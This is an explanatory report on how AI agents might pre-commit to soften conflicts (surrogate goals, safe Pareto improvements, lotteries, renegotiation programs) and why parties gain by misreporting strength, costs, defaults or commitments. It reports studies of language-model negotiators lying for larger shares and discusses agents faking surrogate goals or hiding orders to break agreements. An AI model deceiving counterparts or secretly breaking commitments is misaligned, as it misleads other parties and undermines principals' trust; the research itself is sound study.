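# Misrepresentation incentives when AI agents agree in advance to soften conflicts

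## How agents agree in advance to soften a conflict

AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, increasingly act for people, companies and governments, which are called their principals. When two principals want the same market, contract or territory, their agents may threaten each other or fight, and the fight destroys some of what both sides wanted. A softening agreement is a commitment that the parties make, before they settle a dispute, to replace destructive conflict with a less destructive outcome. This replacement, such as a lottery or a simulated war, is called the surrogate outcome. The parties' default play is what they would have done without the agreement.

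How much each side gains from an agreement to soften a conflict often depends on what the other side believes about its strength, fear of loss, plans, and existing commitments. A party that can influence those beliefs may gain by misreporting. Knowing why rational parties fight and how the main kinds of softening agreement work helps show where false reports could enter.

### Why rational parties fight

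The usual starting point is Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), a political science paper on why states that know war is costly do not find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states are dividing $100. If either goes to war, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each state, so both do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than $30.

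The general version sets the value of the whole prize at 1. State A wins a war with probability *p*, and fighting reduces A's payoff by *c*<sub>A</sub> and B's by *c*<sub>B</sub>. If both states are risk-neutral, war is worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B, so both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, the total that a war would waste, so the more a war would waste, the more room there is for a deal. The result requires a prize that the parties can divide and leaders who do not enjoy gambling, and Fearon considers both assumptions mild.

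Fearon's first explanation for why parties fail to settle within the range is that they have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. If both states in the $100 example feel certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them both. Rational parties with the same information should not disagree like this, so one side must know something the other does not, such as the quality of its weapons, its tactics, its population's patience or an ally's intentions. A party that seems stronger or more determined gets a better settlement, so each side has a reason to exaggerate and neither can take the other's word. Fearon emphasizes this motive because without it the parties could resolve their disagreement by telling each other what they know.

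The second answer is an inability to commit. Even a settlement that both sides prefer can fail if one of them will later have reason to break it. Fearon's main case is preventive war, in which a rising power is willing to promise not to exploit its future strength, but the declining power cannot enforce that promise.

Fearon also considered whether wars happen because some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be divided, and found this explanation weaker. Rivals can usually solve the problem with side payments or a lottery. Fearon notes that Mafia families have avoided wars among themselves by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, since rivals can draw lots even for a throne, provided the loser accepts the result.

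Work on AI agents suggests that incompatible demands can also cause conflict, even when neither side has private information. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals. The first principal values slot 1 at 3 and slot 2 at 1, the second has the reverse preference, and both value slot 3 at 1. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. If each principal is confident enough that the other will give way, both tell their assistants to insist on their own favourite slot, and the meeting doesn't happen even though everyone knows all these values.

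The power to make binding commitments could solve Fearon's second problem, but it could also make incompatible demands more dangerous. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes both effects and warns of commitment races, in which each party hurries to bind itself before the others do. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, imagines two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If verification takes time, both may lock in their demands before either sees what the other has done. An escape clause ("I withdraw if our demands clash") would help, but each may leave it out for fear that the other will exploit it by demanding more.

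### Where the idea came from

Softening agreements do not remove any of these causes. The parties may still misjudge each other or demand too much, but the agreement reduces the harm they suffer when they do. DiGiovanni gives single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, as a historical precedent.

According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, by the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, Caspar Oesterheld first proposed the modern version in unpublished work there in 2016. Tobias Baumann published the first account in a 2017 blog post and coined the term "surrogate goals". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, independently considered a similar idea. Oesterheld later formalized and generalized his idea under the name safe Pareto improvement, or SPI.

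A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off. It is "safe" because this holds whatever the agents' original strategies. The game of Chicken shows why agents might want one. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going. They could agree to toss a coin over who swerves, but if each expects the other to swerve anyway, neither sees the coin toss as an improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that each might claim to expect a win regardless of its real beliefs, since the claim supports a demand that the other side swerve. An SPI avoids the argument about what would have happened without a deal, because it improves on each possible result separately.

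### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives its agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the principal values. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with an example in which Bob has handed some of his business decisions to an AI agent. Alice wants Bob out of a local market and can threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. The agent may give in. If it refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob's business suffers.

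The surrogate goal changes this in four steps:

1. Before any threat arrives, Bob instructs his agent to care about Alice burning $100 exactly as much as it cares about Alice spending $100 on hostile advertisements.
2. Bob makes the instruction credible to Alice.
3. Alice can now threaten to burn the money. The threat costs her the same to carry out and has the same chance of working.
4. The agent responds as it would have responded to the threat of advertisements. If it refuses and Alice burns her $100, Bob loses nothing.

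With a surrogate goal, only Bob commits to anything. Alice keeps her full chance of winning the market, which she would not if Bob vowed never to yield to threats. Bob also does not need to estimate how likely Alice was to threaten him or how much he should pay her to stay away. But the goal does not prevent extortion itself, since the agent may still hand over the market.

When the two threats are exactly equal, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob can give her one by making his agent a little less willing to yield to the original threat. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that if Alice overlooks the surrogate goal, she then faces an agent whose response to ordinary threats has changed. DiGiovanni describes a variant in which the harmless threat works equally well and is very slightly easier for Alice to carry out.

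A surrogate goal deflects threats only if the threatener believes the agent holds it, because a threatener picks its target by what it thinks the agent cares about. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann gives the example of an agent that comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres across. Such spheres practically never occur, so the goal does not interfere with the agent's ordinary business. Baumann notes that the agent may be tempted only to pretend to have changed. If the bluff works, the threatener threatens to create a sphere, and the agent can ignore the threat. If the threatener sees through the bluff, it goes back to threatening the original goal. An agent that really does care about the sphere would instead want to hide that fact, because others knowing it invites threats. Baumann therefore recommends announcing the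 change before making it.

Baumann also wanted surrogate goals to leave threats about as attractive as they were before. A goal that weakens threateners gives them a reason to punish whoever adopts it, and the punishment would harm the original goal. Making threats easier, on the other hand, encourages more extortion.

Both sides can make such a change together. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), two countries dispute a desert with oil under it, and each parliament leaves the decision to a commission. If both commissions send troops, the resulting war is worth −3 to each country. The parliaments can instruct the commissions to send a political leader instead of troops, and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were worth −3. The commissions then face the same rewards as before, so they have no reason to bargain differently,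 but a clash between leaders is actually worth 1 to each country. Each instruction must depend on the other country issuing the matching one, since otherwise a country could send its army against an undefended neighbour. Each side must therefore be able to read the other's instructions and trust that they are binding.

### Simulated wars and weighted lotteries

The second kind of agreement preserves each party's chance of winning a war but avoids the destruction. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé describe two parties, A and B, who would by default fight over a territory. The parties instead tell their delegates to accept a lottery that gives the territory to A with the probability that A would have won the war. Alternatively, the parties can simulate the war and honour the result.

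Both sides have to commit before the fighting starts. They agree on a way to find each side's odds of winning, bargain as they would have anyway, and promise that if bargaining fails, the loser of the lottery or simulation will hand over the prize. In the $100 example, an even lottery is worth $50 to each state, while war is worth $30. In general, A's expected payoff is *p* instead of *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B's is 1 − *p* instead of 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>, because each side keeps its chance of winning and avoids its cost of fighting. War was already a gamble at the same odds, so even a party that dislikes risk loses nothing by the exchange.

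Agents can agree in advance to soften a conflict even if their goals are completely opposed. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on bargaining between AI systems, makes one exception, for agents that value harm to the other side as an end in itself, because the destruction is part of what they want.

A lottery requires less knowledge of how the other side makes decisions than a surrogate goal does. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, distinguish promises that an observer can check afterwards from promises about an agent's motives. Promises to hold a fair draw and to give up the territory after losing are of the first kind. Public sources of randomness can make the draw checkable, and courts or the fear of a bad reputation can enforce the result. Showing that an agent has different goals requires seeing how it makes decisions, which may be possible for some software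 but is hardly possible for a cabinet of ministers.

The lottery needs enforcement to prevent a war. A state that loses the $100 draw gets nothing, and it still has its army. If going to war is still worth $30 to it, it will fight unless something makes it keep its word.

The odds of victory are the other weak point. *Update for readers*, a plain-language account of the work by DiGiovanni and colleagues, states that these odds must be common knowledge, meaning that both sides know them, know that the other knows them, and so on. In Fearon's first cause of war, the sides lack this common knowledge. A simulation is only as accurate as its figures for troops, weapons and plans, and each side is the best source for its own figures. Verifying that the loser kept the agreement does not show whether those figures were accurate.

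### Renegotiation after demands clash

The third kind of agreement applies only when bargaining has failed. A renegotiation program bargains as it originally would and, if conflict results, proposes a less harmful outcome to similar programs. DiGiovanni treats the simulated war as one instance, with the simulation as the less harmful outcome, but the fallback need not resemble a war.

In DiGiovanni's own example, two agents are negotiating over the values they will build into a more powerful successor, and each submits a program to a central server. A's original program demands a 50% say, whatever happens. B's demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands total more than 100%, so the device goes off. In the revised version, each agent keeps its demand but adds a clause to its program. If the demands clash and the other program contains a similar clause, the program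 proposes that both sides attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. The two proposals match, so the agents carry them out, and the resulting conflict is far less destructive.

In the procedure DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé describe, a renegotiation program first checks whether its counterpart is also a renegotiation program. If not, it plays its default. Otherwise, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other and applies its own rule for improving on that result. If both programs' rules select the same improvement, both carry it out; otherwise, both play their defaults. In the meeting example, a suitable rule would replace every failed meeting with slot 3, which is worth 1 to each principal, while a failed meeting is worth 0.

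Each party writes its own program and commits to it before it knows what the other will demand. In the formal model, each program reads the other's source code, including the part that determines how the other would have behaved towards a party without a renegotiation clause. In DiGiovanni's example, party B demands 80% whether or not party A will renegotiate. If B would have demanded 50% from an A without the clause, A would have done better to leave it out. A needs to check B's code to rule this out, because B's actual demand doesn't show what B would have demanded if A had no clause.

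### Private information and a worked example

Much of the research on these agreements leaves out private information. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 essay, assumes there is none, on the expectation that including it would not qualitatively change which remedies look most promising. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, had earlier called private information a neglected source of waste and extended the theory of mutually transparent programs to cover it. Whether the omission is harmless depends on the agreement. If the agreement is a lottery that needs the true odds, the omission leaves out the hardest problem, which is learning those odds.

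Economists call a party's private information, such as its strength or its cost of fighting, its type. Suppose the parties report their types and a rule turns the reports into an outcome. The rule is incentive compatible if no party gains by misreporting its type when the others report truthfully. A participation constraint requires each party to expect at least as much from joining as from refusing. A strong party can expect more from a fight than a weak one, so it needs a better offer before it will join. A rule can meet either condition and fail the other. For example, a rule that splits the prize equally whatever the parties report gives nobody a reason to lie, but a sufficiently strong party will refuse it and fight.

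A small numerical example, invented for this report, illustrates this. Two sides dispute a prize worth 1. Each side is independently strong or weak with equal probability, and knows its own strength but not its opponent's. If they fight, equally matched sides each win half the time, and a strong side beats a weak one with probability 0.8. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.12, whoever wins. Both sides are risk-neutral.

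| Pairing | First side's chance of winning | First side's value from fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Strong against strong | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Strong against weak | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Weak against strong | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Weak against weak | 0.5 | 0.38 |

Before it meets its opponent, a strong side gives equal weight to the first two rows and expects (0.38 + 0.68) / 2 = 0.53 from fighting. A weak side expects (0.08 + 0.38) / 2 = 0.23. These figures are the participation constraints for a side that knows only its own strength, meaning the least a softening agreement must offer it. In every pairing, fighting wastes 0.24 of the prize.

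A lottery at the true odds would avoid all of that waste. A strong side would expect 0.65 from it and a weak side 0.35, so each would gain 0.12 by joining. But whoever sets the odds must rely on the two sides to report how strong they are.

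## What can be misreported, and how a false report pays

In that lottery, a weak side that reports its strength honestly expects a share of 0.35. If it claims to be strong while its opponent tells the truth, it gets even odds against a strong opponent and a 0.8 chance of winning against a weak one, so it expects 0.65. The lie nearly doubles its expected share, and it isn't exposed because no battle takes place.

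A party can also gain by misreporting how much it would lose by fighting, how it would play by default, or what it has committed to. Some of these lies are much easier to catch than others.

| What a party misreports | A typical false report | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of conflict | "A fight would hardly hurt us." | Financial records, or heavy losses in a real fight |
| Strength | "We would probably win." | An inspection, or a defeat |
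| Default play | "Without this deal I would have stood firm." | Very little, because the deal replaces the default |
| Commitment | "My agent now cares about this harmless target." | The agent's code, or its response to a threat |

Parties that really arm themselves or really harden their demands because they expect an agreement are a separate problem, since they tell no lie.

### Understating the cost of conflict

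A natural way to settle a dispute is to give each side what it would expect from fighting, then split the savings from peace equally. This puts the settlement at the midpoint of the bargaining range, so side 1 receives *p* + (*c*<sub>2</sub> − *c*<sub>1</sub>)/2, where *p* is its chance of winning.

Suppose *p* is 0.5 and each side's true cost is 0.12. Honest reports give each side 0.50. If side 1 claims a cost of 0.02, its share rises to 0.5 + (0.12 − 0.02)/2 = 0.55. Side 2 gets 0.45, which is still more than the 0.38 it would expect from fighting, so it may accept even if it suspects the lie.

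Each side gains half of any cost it conceals, regardless of what the other side reports, so both have reason to understate their costs. If both claim 0.02, the split returns to 0.50 and neither gains. When the true costs differ, mutual lying favours the side with the higher cost. For example, if the true costs are 0.20 for side 1 and 0.04 for side 2, side 1 gets 0.42 when both report honestly and 0.50 when both claim to have no costs.

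Lies about the cost of fighting change how the prize is split but don't cause a war, as long as both sides accept the same probability of victory, *p*, and neither claims to profit from fighting. Exaggerating strength is more dangerous. Suppose each side claims a 0.6 chance of victory and a cost of 0.02, which would make fighting worth 0.58 to it. The two claims total 1.16, so no split of a prize worth 1 can satisfy both. If neither backs down, they fight, and each can actually expect only 0.38.

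Slantchev and Tarar argue in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2009) that high expectations lead to war only through what the parties do about their disagreement. One side may deliberately risk war to prove that its claim is serious, or make a low offer and gamble that the other side is weaker than it says.

Language-model agents already make false claims of this kind. *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a study of bargaining between such agents, reproduces a negotiation in which an agent stands to gain from a deal but claims the opposite in its public message. In *PieArena* (2026), which ranks language agents in realistic negotiations, agents that lied more than their counterparts tended to win a larger share of the joint gains, by 3.23 percentage points for each extra lie per message. Agents with better reputations than their counterparts tended to win a smaller share.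 A gap of typical size in lying went with a share about 1.9 points larger, and one in reputation with a share about 1.8 points smaller. The analysis adjusts for the models and the scenario, but it cannot show that lying caused the larger shares.

Training can strengthen an agent's tendency to misreport. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, became a stronger but less honest bargainer after training that rewarded it for its bargaining payoff. When buyer and seller trained together, sellers became aggressive and did well. The two sides did not settle into cooperation, and their combined payoff was lower than that of the untrained agents.

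### Hiding a fear of risk

A party that fears risk has more to lose if talks break down, so it has a reason to hide that fear, just as it hides its costs. Economists have studied this lie most closely under the Nash bargaining rule, which picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over disagreement. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that a party does better under this rule when its opponent is more risk-averse.

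In an example from Kıbrıs (2008), *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, the European Union and a country that wants to join it negotiate a tariff *t* between 0 and 1. The country wants a high tariff, the Union wants a low one, and both get 0 if talks fail. If the country values the tariff at *t* and the Union values it at 1 − *t*, the Nash rule maximizes *t*(1 − *t*) and sets the tariff at 1/2. A risk-averse country might instead value the tariff at √*t*. The rule then maximizes √*t*(1 − *t*), which lowers the tariff to 1/3. If the country hides its risk aversion by reporting *t* instead of √*t*, the tariff returns to 1/2.

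The Union has the same incentive. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, showed that when two risk-averse parties divide a single good, each does best by claiming as little risk aversion as the rules allow, whatever the other claims. Both therefore claim to be indifferent to risk, and they split the good equally. As in the cost example, the lies cancel out, and the party with more to hide, here the more risk-averse one, does better than if both had been honest.

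With several goods, the parties can also lie about which goods they want, and no single lie is best in every case. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, found that the result can still be quite good. For a class of rules that includes Nash's, one equilibrium of the lying game is the division that a competitive market would produce if both parties had equal incomes. But Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, warns that lying can also lead to a division that is worse for both parties than another they could have chosen.

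Crawford and Varian's result also assumes that each party may claim to be indifferent to risk but not to enjoy it. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, sees no reason for a liar to respect that limit when no arbitrator imposes it. Without the limit, many outcomes become possible. In one of Gómez's examples, the more risk-averse party gets 1/3 of the goods with honest reports, 1/2 with limited lies, and anything from 1/4 to 1/2 with unlimited lies. The parties may also make claims so greedy that they cannot agree, in which case a coin toss decides who gets everything in Gómez's model.

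Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that a bargainer can be more cautious than another about nearly every gamble and still be tougher against every opponent. The exceptions are gambles that could end in a breakdown of talks or something about as bad. A party therefore gains most by hiding its fear of breakdown, and a general dislike of risk may not weaken its bargaining position at all.

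Lotteries can reverse the incentive to understate risk aversion. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, considered agreements that might leave a party worse off than if it had refused. A risk-averse party needs better terms to accept such a gamble, so a party may gain by exaggerating its risk aversion. This matters when a lottery replaces a tense but stable standoff, because the loser gives up something it could have kept. It matters less when the lottery replaces a war at the same odds, because the loser was already risking defeat. Osborne's model of bargaining as a war of attrition also found that a party may want to seem more risk-averse than it is.

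How a party lies can also depend on what it wants from the other side. Yoder contrasts coercive bargaining, in which states exaggerate how far their goals conflict in order to gain leverage, with reassurance, in which they try to show that their goals are compatible. The same party might present itself as friendly while it seeks an agreement and as hostile once the terms are under discussion.

### Strength and simulated wars

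A party can gain a lot from a small change in what its opponent believes about its strength. Slantchev and Tarar consider a side that makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing whether its opponent is strong or weak. With the numbers from the worked example, if everyone knows that the side making the offer is weak, a strong opponent expects 0.68 from fighting and a weak one expects 0.38.

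An offer of 0.68 always secures peace and leaves the offering side with 0.32. An offer of 0.38 leaves it with 0.62 if the opponent is weak, but leads to a war worth only 0.08 to it if the opponent is strong. Offering 0.68 is better only if the offering side's estimate of the chance that the opponent is strong exceeds 0.30/0.54, or about 0.56, so at an estimate of 0.50 it offers 0.38. A weak opponent that can raise this estimate from 0.50 to 0.57 gets 0.68 instead of 0.38.

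A strong opponent cannot prove its strength by saying so, because a weak one could make the same claim. At even odds, it therefore receives an offer of 0.38 and goes to war.

A simulated war may not fully avoid this problem. The parties give the simulator detailed information instead of a general claim to be strong, but some of that information loses its value once the other side knows it. Suppose one side has found a flaw in its rival's software that it could use to disable the rival's defences. Revealing the flaw to prove its strength would let the rival fix it, but if it keeps the flaw secret, the simulation gives it worse odds than it would have in a real war.

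The side with the secret weapon could disclose it only to a neutral simulator, but the result may still reveal the secret. A rival that expected an easy victory and learns that its chance of winning is only 50% can infer that it has missed something. If it is still free to reject the result, it can do so and search its systems for the flaw. Both sides therefore need to commit to the result before the simulation runs. The rival may then learn about the weapon, but it also bears the consequences of losing to it, as it would in a war.

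Early commitment doesn't solve everything. A side that suspects a secret weapon has a reason to delay signing while it looks for one. And once a simulation has exposed a weapon, its owner may not be able to use it in the next dispute.

Early commitment also doesn't stop a side from claiming a weapon it doesn't have. Because real weapons of this kind are kept secret, a false claim is hard to disprove. If the weapon supposedly exploits a flaw in the rival's software, the simulator could test it on a copy of that software, but the rival would have to supply the copy and could secretly strengthen it first. Other inputs, such as how long a population would tolerate a war, are even harder to test.

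### Claiming that one would have stood firm

Some agreements depend on what the parties would have done without them. In Chicken, for example, an agreement might depend on each driver's claim that it would have won.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's payoffs for the game show how much this claim can be worth. Each driver gets −9 if neither swerves and 3 if both do. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 5. A coin toss over who swerves is therefore worth an average of 3 to each driver. A driver that persuades the other it was going to win can reject the toss and hold out for 5. If both drivers make this claim, they demand a combined 10, but no outcome gives them more than 6 in total.

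A lie about the default is harder to expose than one about cost or strength, because once an agreement replaces the default, nobody sees what it would have been. A driver may not even be sure what it would have done.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* describes agreements that Sauerberg and Oesterheld call default-conditional commitments. Each party credibly reveals its default, which is what it would have done without the agreement, and the parties commit to a rule that assigns an outcome to each combination of defaults. When everyone takes part, the defaults and the rule determine the result, so nobody has to predict how the others will behave under the agreement. To be a safe Pareto improvement, the rule only has to improve on some wasteful outcomes and make none worse. Such a rule exists whenever reasonable play could lead to an outcome that the parties could jointly improve on.

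In Chicken, the rule could be that if both drivers would have kept going, they toss a coin to decide who swerves, and otherwise the default result stands. If both report honestly, the rule replaces a crash worth −9 to each driver with a coin toss worth an average of 3 to each, and changes no other result.

If nobody can check the reports, a driver always gets a higher payoff by claiming "I would have kept going." The claim brings 5 instead of 3 if the other driver reports that it would have swerved, and 3 instead of 1 if the other driver makes the same claim. Both drivers therefore make the claim whatever they would really have done, and they always toss the coin. A driver that would really have won now expects 3 instead of 5, so the agreement is no longer safe for it.

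For the agreement to work, each party must show what it would otherwise have done and that it did not choose this default to exploit the rule. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call the ability to reveal a default a strong assumption, but they give two cases in which it could hold. Everyone might know that a player plans to copy a public figure's strategy or to follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. The player cannot easily adjust such a default, because someone else determines it. Few parties to a serious dispute are likely to plan this way.

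The renegotiation programs of DiGiovanni and colleagues can read each other's defaults in the code. The Center on Long-Term Risk is investigating whether surrogate goals could make such detailed checks unnecessary. If a principal gives its agent a surrogate goal and leaves all the bargaining to it, others might only need to check that the agent's goal has changed.

### Lying about the commitment itself

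The temptation to fake a surrogate goal can be large. Suppose the market in the Alice and Bob example is worth $500 to Bob, and his agent gives in to half of all threats. With a genuine surrogate goal, Bob expects to lose $250 each time Alice threatens to burn her money. A successful bluff would save him the full $250. But Alice knows this, so she has reason to doubt Bob even when he is telling the truth.

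If Alice doubts a genuine surrogate goal, she goes back to threatening Bob's business. Baumann argues that the agent is then no worse off than without the surrogate goal, because it still cares about its original goal and responds to threats against it. He suggests that a threatener might one day run a faithful simulation of the agent to check whether it has really adopted the surrogate goal. Developers could also build in the surrogate goal from the start, so that nobody has to prove a later change. Researchers can already test whether a language-model agent acts on its surrogate goal, though passing in one setting does not guarantee the same behaviour in a real dispute.

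Private information can also make the original goal look like the better target to threateners. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* suggests making the surrogate goal more attractive to them, so that they still choose it. A tiny concession would be enough if there were no private information. When there is, a larger concession makes the threat more likely to target the surrogate goal but also weakens the agent's bargaining position.

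A party may also pretend to be bound to a position. In Gómez's model, whoever first makes a binding claim about its preferences can choose among the possible divisions. A false claim to be bound can have the same effect if the other side believes it. In the $100 example, one state might say that its agent cannot accept less than $60. If the other state believes this, it accepts the remaining $40, because it expects only $30 from war. The first state then gains $10 over an even split.

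A state can gain even more by hiding a commitment. Suppose two states, for each of which war is worth $30, agree to toss a coin for the $100, but one has secretly ordered its army to fight if it loses. Half the time it wins the toss and takes the $100, and the rest of the time it goes to war, so it gets $65 on average, compared with $50 if it honours the agreement. The honest state gets nothing when it loses the toss and has to fight when it wins, so it averages $15. It would have done better to refuse the toss and go to war.

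A party can submit instructions that include a promise to accept the result, then secretly order another agent to break it. The other side can check that the instructions include the promise, but reading them may not reveal the secret order. It also needs to know that none of the party's other agents has orders to break the promise.

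## When honest reports and guaranteed settlement are incompatible

Parties benefit from lying about cost and strength because of the rules for settling disputes, so better rules might stop the lying. The parties could bargain over many rounds, take turns making offers, or report to a mediator instead of to each other. There are endlessly many such procedures, too many to test one at a time, but a theorem called the revelation principle makes it possible to test them all together. In some disputes, no procedure can guarantee a settlement that every party would rather accept than fight.

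### A test for every procedure at once

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party could do better by changing only its own. The revelation principle is that for any equilibrium of any procedure, however complicated, there is another procedure in which the parties only report their types, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and each combination of types leads to the same outcome as in the original equilibrium.

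Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, prove this in a few lines. Suppose a mediator knows the parties' strategies in an equilibrium of the original procedure. The mediator asks each party for its type in confidence, works out what a party of that type would have done, and carries out the result. If a weak party could gain by telling the mediator that it was strong, it could also have gained in the original procedure by acting as a strong party does. In an equilibrium no party can gain by changing its strategy, so no party can gain by lying to the mediator.

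*Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) has an example which shows that the mediator does not make the original behaviour any more honest. Country 1 can challenge country 2 over a prize worth 1. Country 2 can give in or resist, and if it resists, country 1 can back down or fight. Each country knows only its own cost of fighting. To put numbers on the example, suppose that each country would win a war half the time and that each one's cost is equally likely to be 0.1 or 2. In one equilibrium, country 1 always challenges, and country 2 resists only if its cost is low. If country 2 resists, a low-cost country 1 fights, while a high-cost country 1, which was bluffing, backs down.

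In the mediator's version, the countries report their costs and the mediator applies this table:

| | Country 2 reports a low cost | Country 2 reports a high cost |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 reports a low cost | War | Country 2 gives in |
| Country 1 reports a high cost | Country 1 backs down | Country 2 gives in |

A high-cost country 1 now tells the truth, and the mediator bluffs on its behalf. Country 2 gives in half the time, so country 1 expects a payoff of 0.5. If country 1 claimed a low cost instead, it would still win the prize half the time, but otherwise it would fight a war worth −1.5 to it, for an average of −0.25.

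Only the threat of that war keeps a high-cost country 1 honest. Suppose the countries agree to soften the conflict by dividing the prize equally wherever the table lists "War". A high-cost country 1 would then expect 0.75 from claiming a low cost and 0.5 from telling the truth, so it would lie.

The revelation principle is most useful for proving impossibility results. Any procedure that guaranteed peace would have an honest counterpart with the same outcomes, so if no honest reporting procedure can guarantee peace, no procedure can, whether it uses mediators, threats, simulations or months of talks.

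The proof assumes that a weak party can make any report that a strong one can, so it does not cover a party that can back up its report with evidence no weak party could produce. The proof also assumes that the parties play an equilibrium, which new or poorly designed agents may not do.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

The best-known impossibility result of this kind is about a sale. A seller owns an object and a buyer may want it, but neither knows how much the other values it. Ideally, the object would change hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never otherwise. Economists call this full efficiency. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can achieve it under the following conditions:

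- Each trader knows its own value and treats the other's as a random draw. The two draws are independent.
- Each value can fall anywhere within a range, and the two ranges overlap, so the traders cannot be sure in advance that a sale would benefit them both.
- Both traders are risk-neutral.
- Each trader already knows its own value when it decides whether to take part, and it refuses if it expects to lose by taking part.
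- Nobody else puts money into the deal.

The proof starts from the lies each trader could tell. A buyer that values the object at 0.8 can act like one that values it at 0.7. It would get the object as often and at the same price as the 0.7 buyer, but each purchase would be worth 0.1 more to it. To keep the 0.8 buyer honest, a rule must give it an expected gain that exceeds the 0.7 buyer's by at least 0.1 times the 0.7 buyer's chance of a purchase. The same holds for every step down the range. Adding up the steps gives the minimum expected gain for a buyer of each value, which economists call its information rent.

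Sellers can misreport too, by overstating what the object is worth to them, so they also need rents. Both sides' rents have to come out of the gains from trade. The more often low-value buyers and high-value sellers trade, the larger the rents the others need. Under a fully efficient rule, the rents always add up to more than the gains.

Suppose that both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Under full efficiency, a buyer with value *b* buys whenever the seller's value is below *b*, which happens with probability *b*. Its information rent is the sum of these probabilities over all lower values, or *b*²/2, which averages 1/6 across all buyers. Sellers also need 1/6 on average, so the rents total 1/3. The average gain from trade is only 1/6, so an outsider would have to provide an average subsidy of 1/6, equal to the entire gain from trade.

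Without a subsidy, the traders have to give up some worthwhile sales. One way is to allow a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least *d*. The average gain from trade is then (1 − *d*)²(1 + 2*d*)/6, and the rents total (1 − *d*)³/3. The two are equal when *d* is 1/4.

| Minimum gap | Chance of a sale | Average gain from trade | Total information rents | Money left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
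| 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | −1/6 |
| 1/4 | 9/32 | 9/64 | 9/64 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/24 | 1/24 |

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no feasible rule of any kind does better than the one with a gap of 1/4. It blocks almost half of the worthwhile sales, but these are the least valuable ones, so it still achieves gains of 9/64 out of a possible 1/6, or about 84%. The last row shows the most profitable rule for a broker who controls the trade. The broker blocks more sales than is needed to keep reports honest and keeps the difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives.

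A simple auction achieves the same result as the rule with a gap of 1/4, even though both traders lie. The buyer and seller each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which a seller with value *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. If the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they miss a deal that would have benefited both.

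Traders who do not play an equilibrium can do better or worse than this. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) considers traders who think only one or two steps ahead. A trader who thinks one step ahead assumes that the other side names its price at random, and so bargains too hard. Two such traders make a deal only 12.5% of the time. A trader who thinks two steps ahead expects to face a one-step trader, and so asks for less. Two of these traders, each wrong about the other, make a deal about 35% of the time, compared with 28% under the best equilibrium rule. The theorem therefore limits what well-informed strategic agents can achieve, but not necessarily what agents that misjudge each other can.

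Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best feasible rule always secures at least half of the possible gains when the two traders' values are independent, and that no higher guarantee is possible. When the values are correlated, no rule that balances its budget can guarantee any fixed share of the gains, according to *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026).

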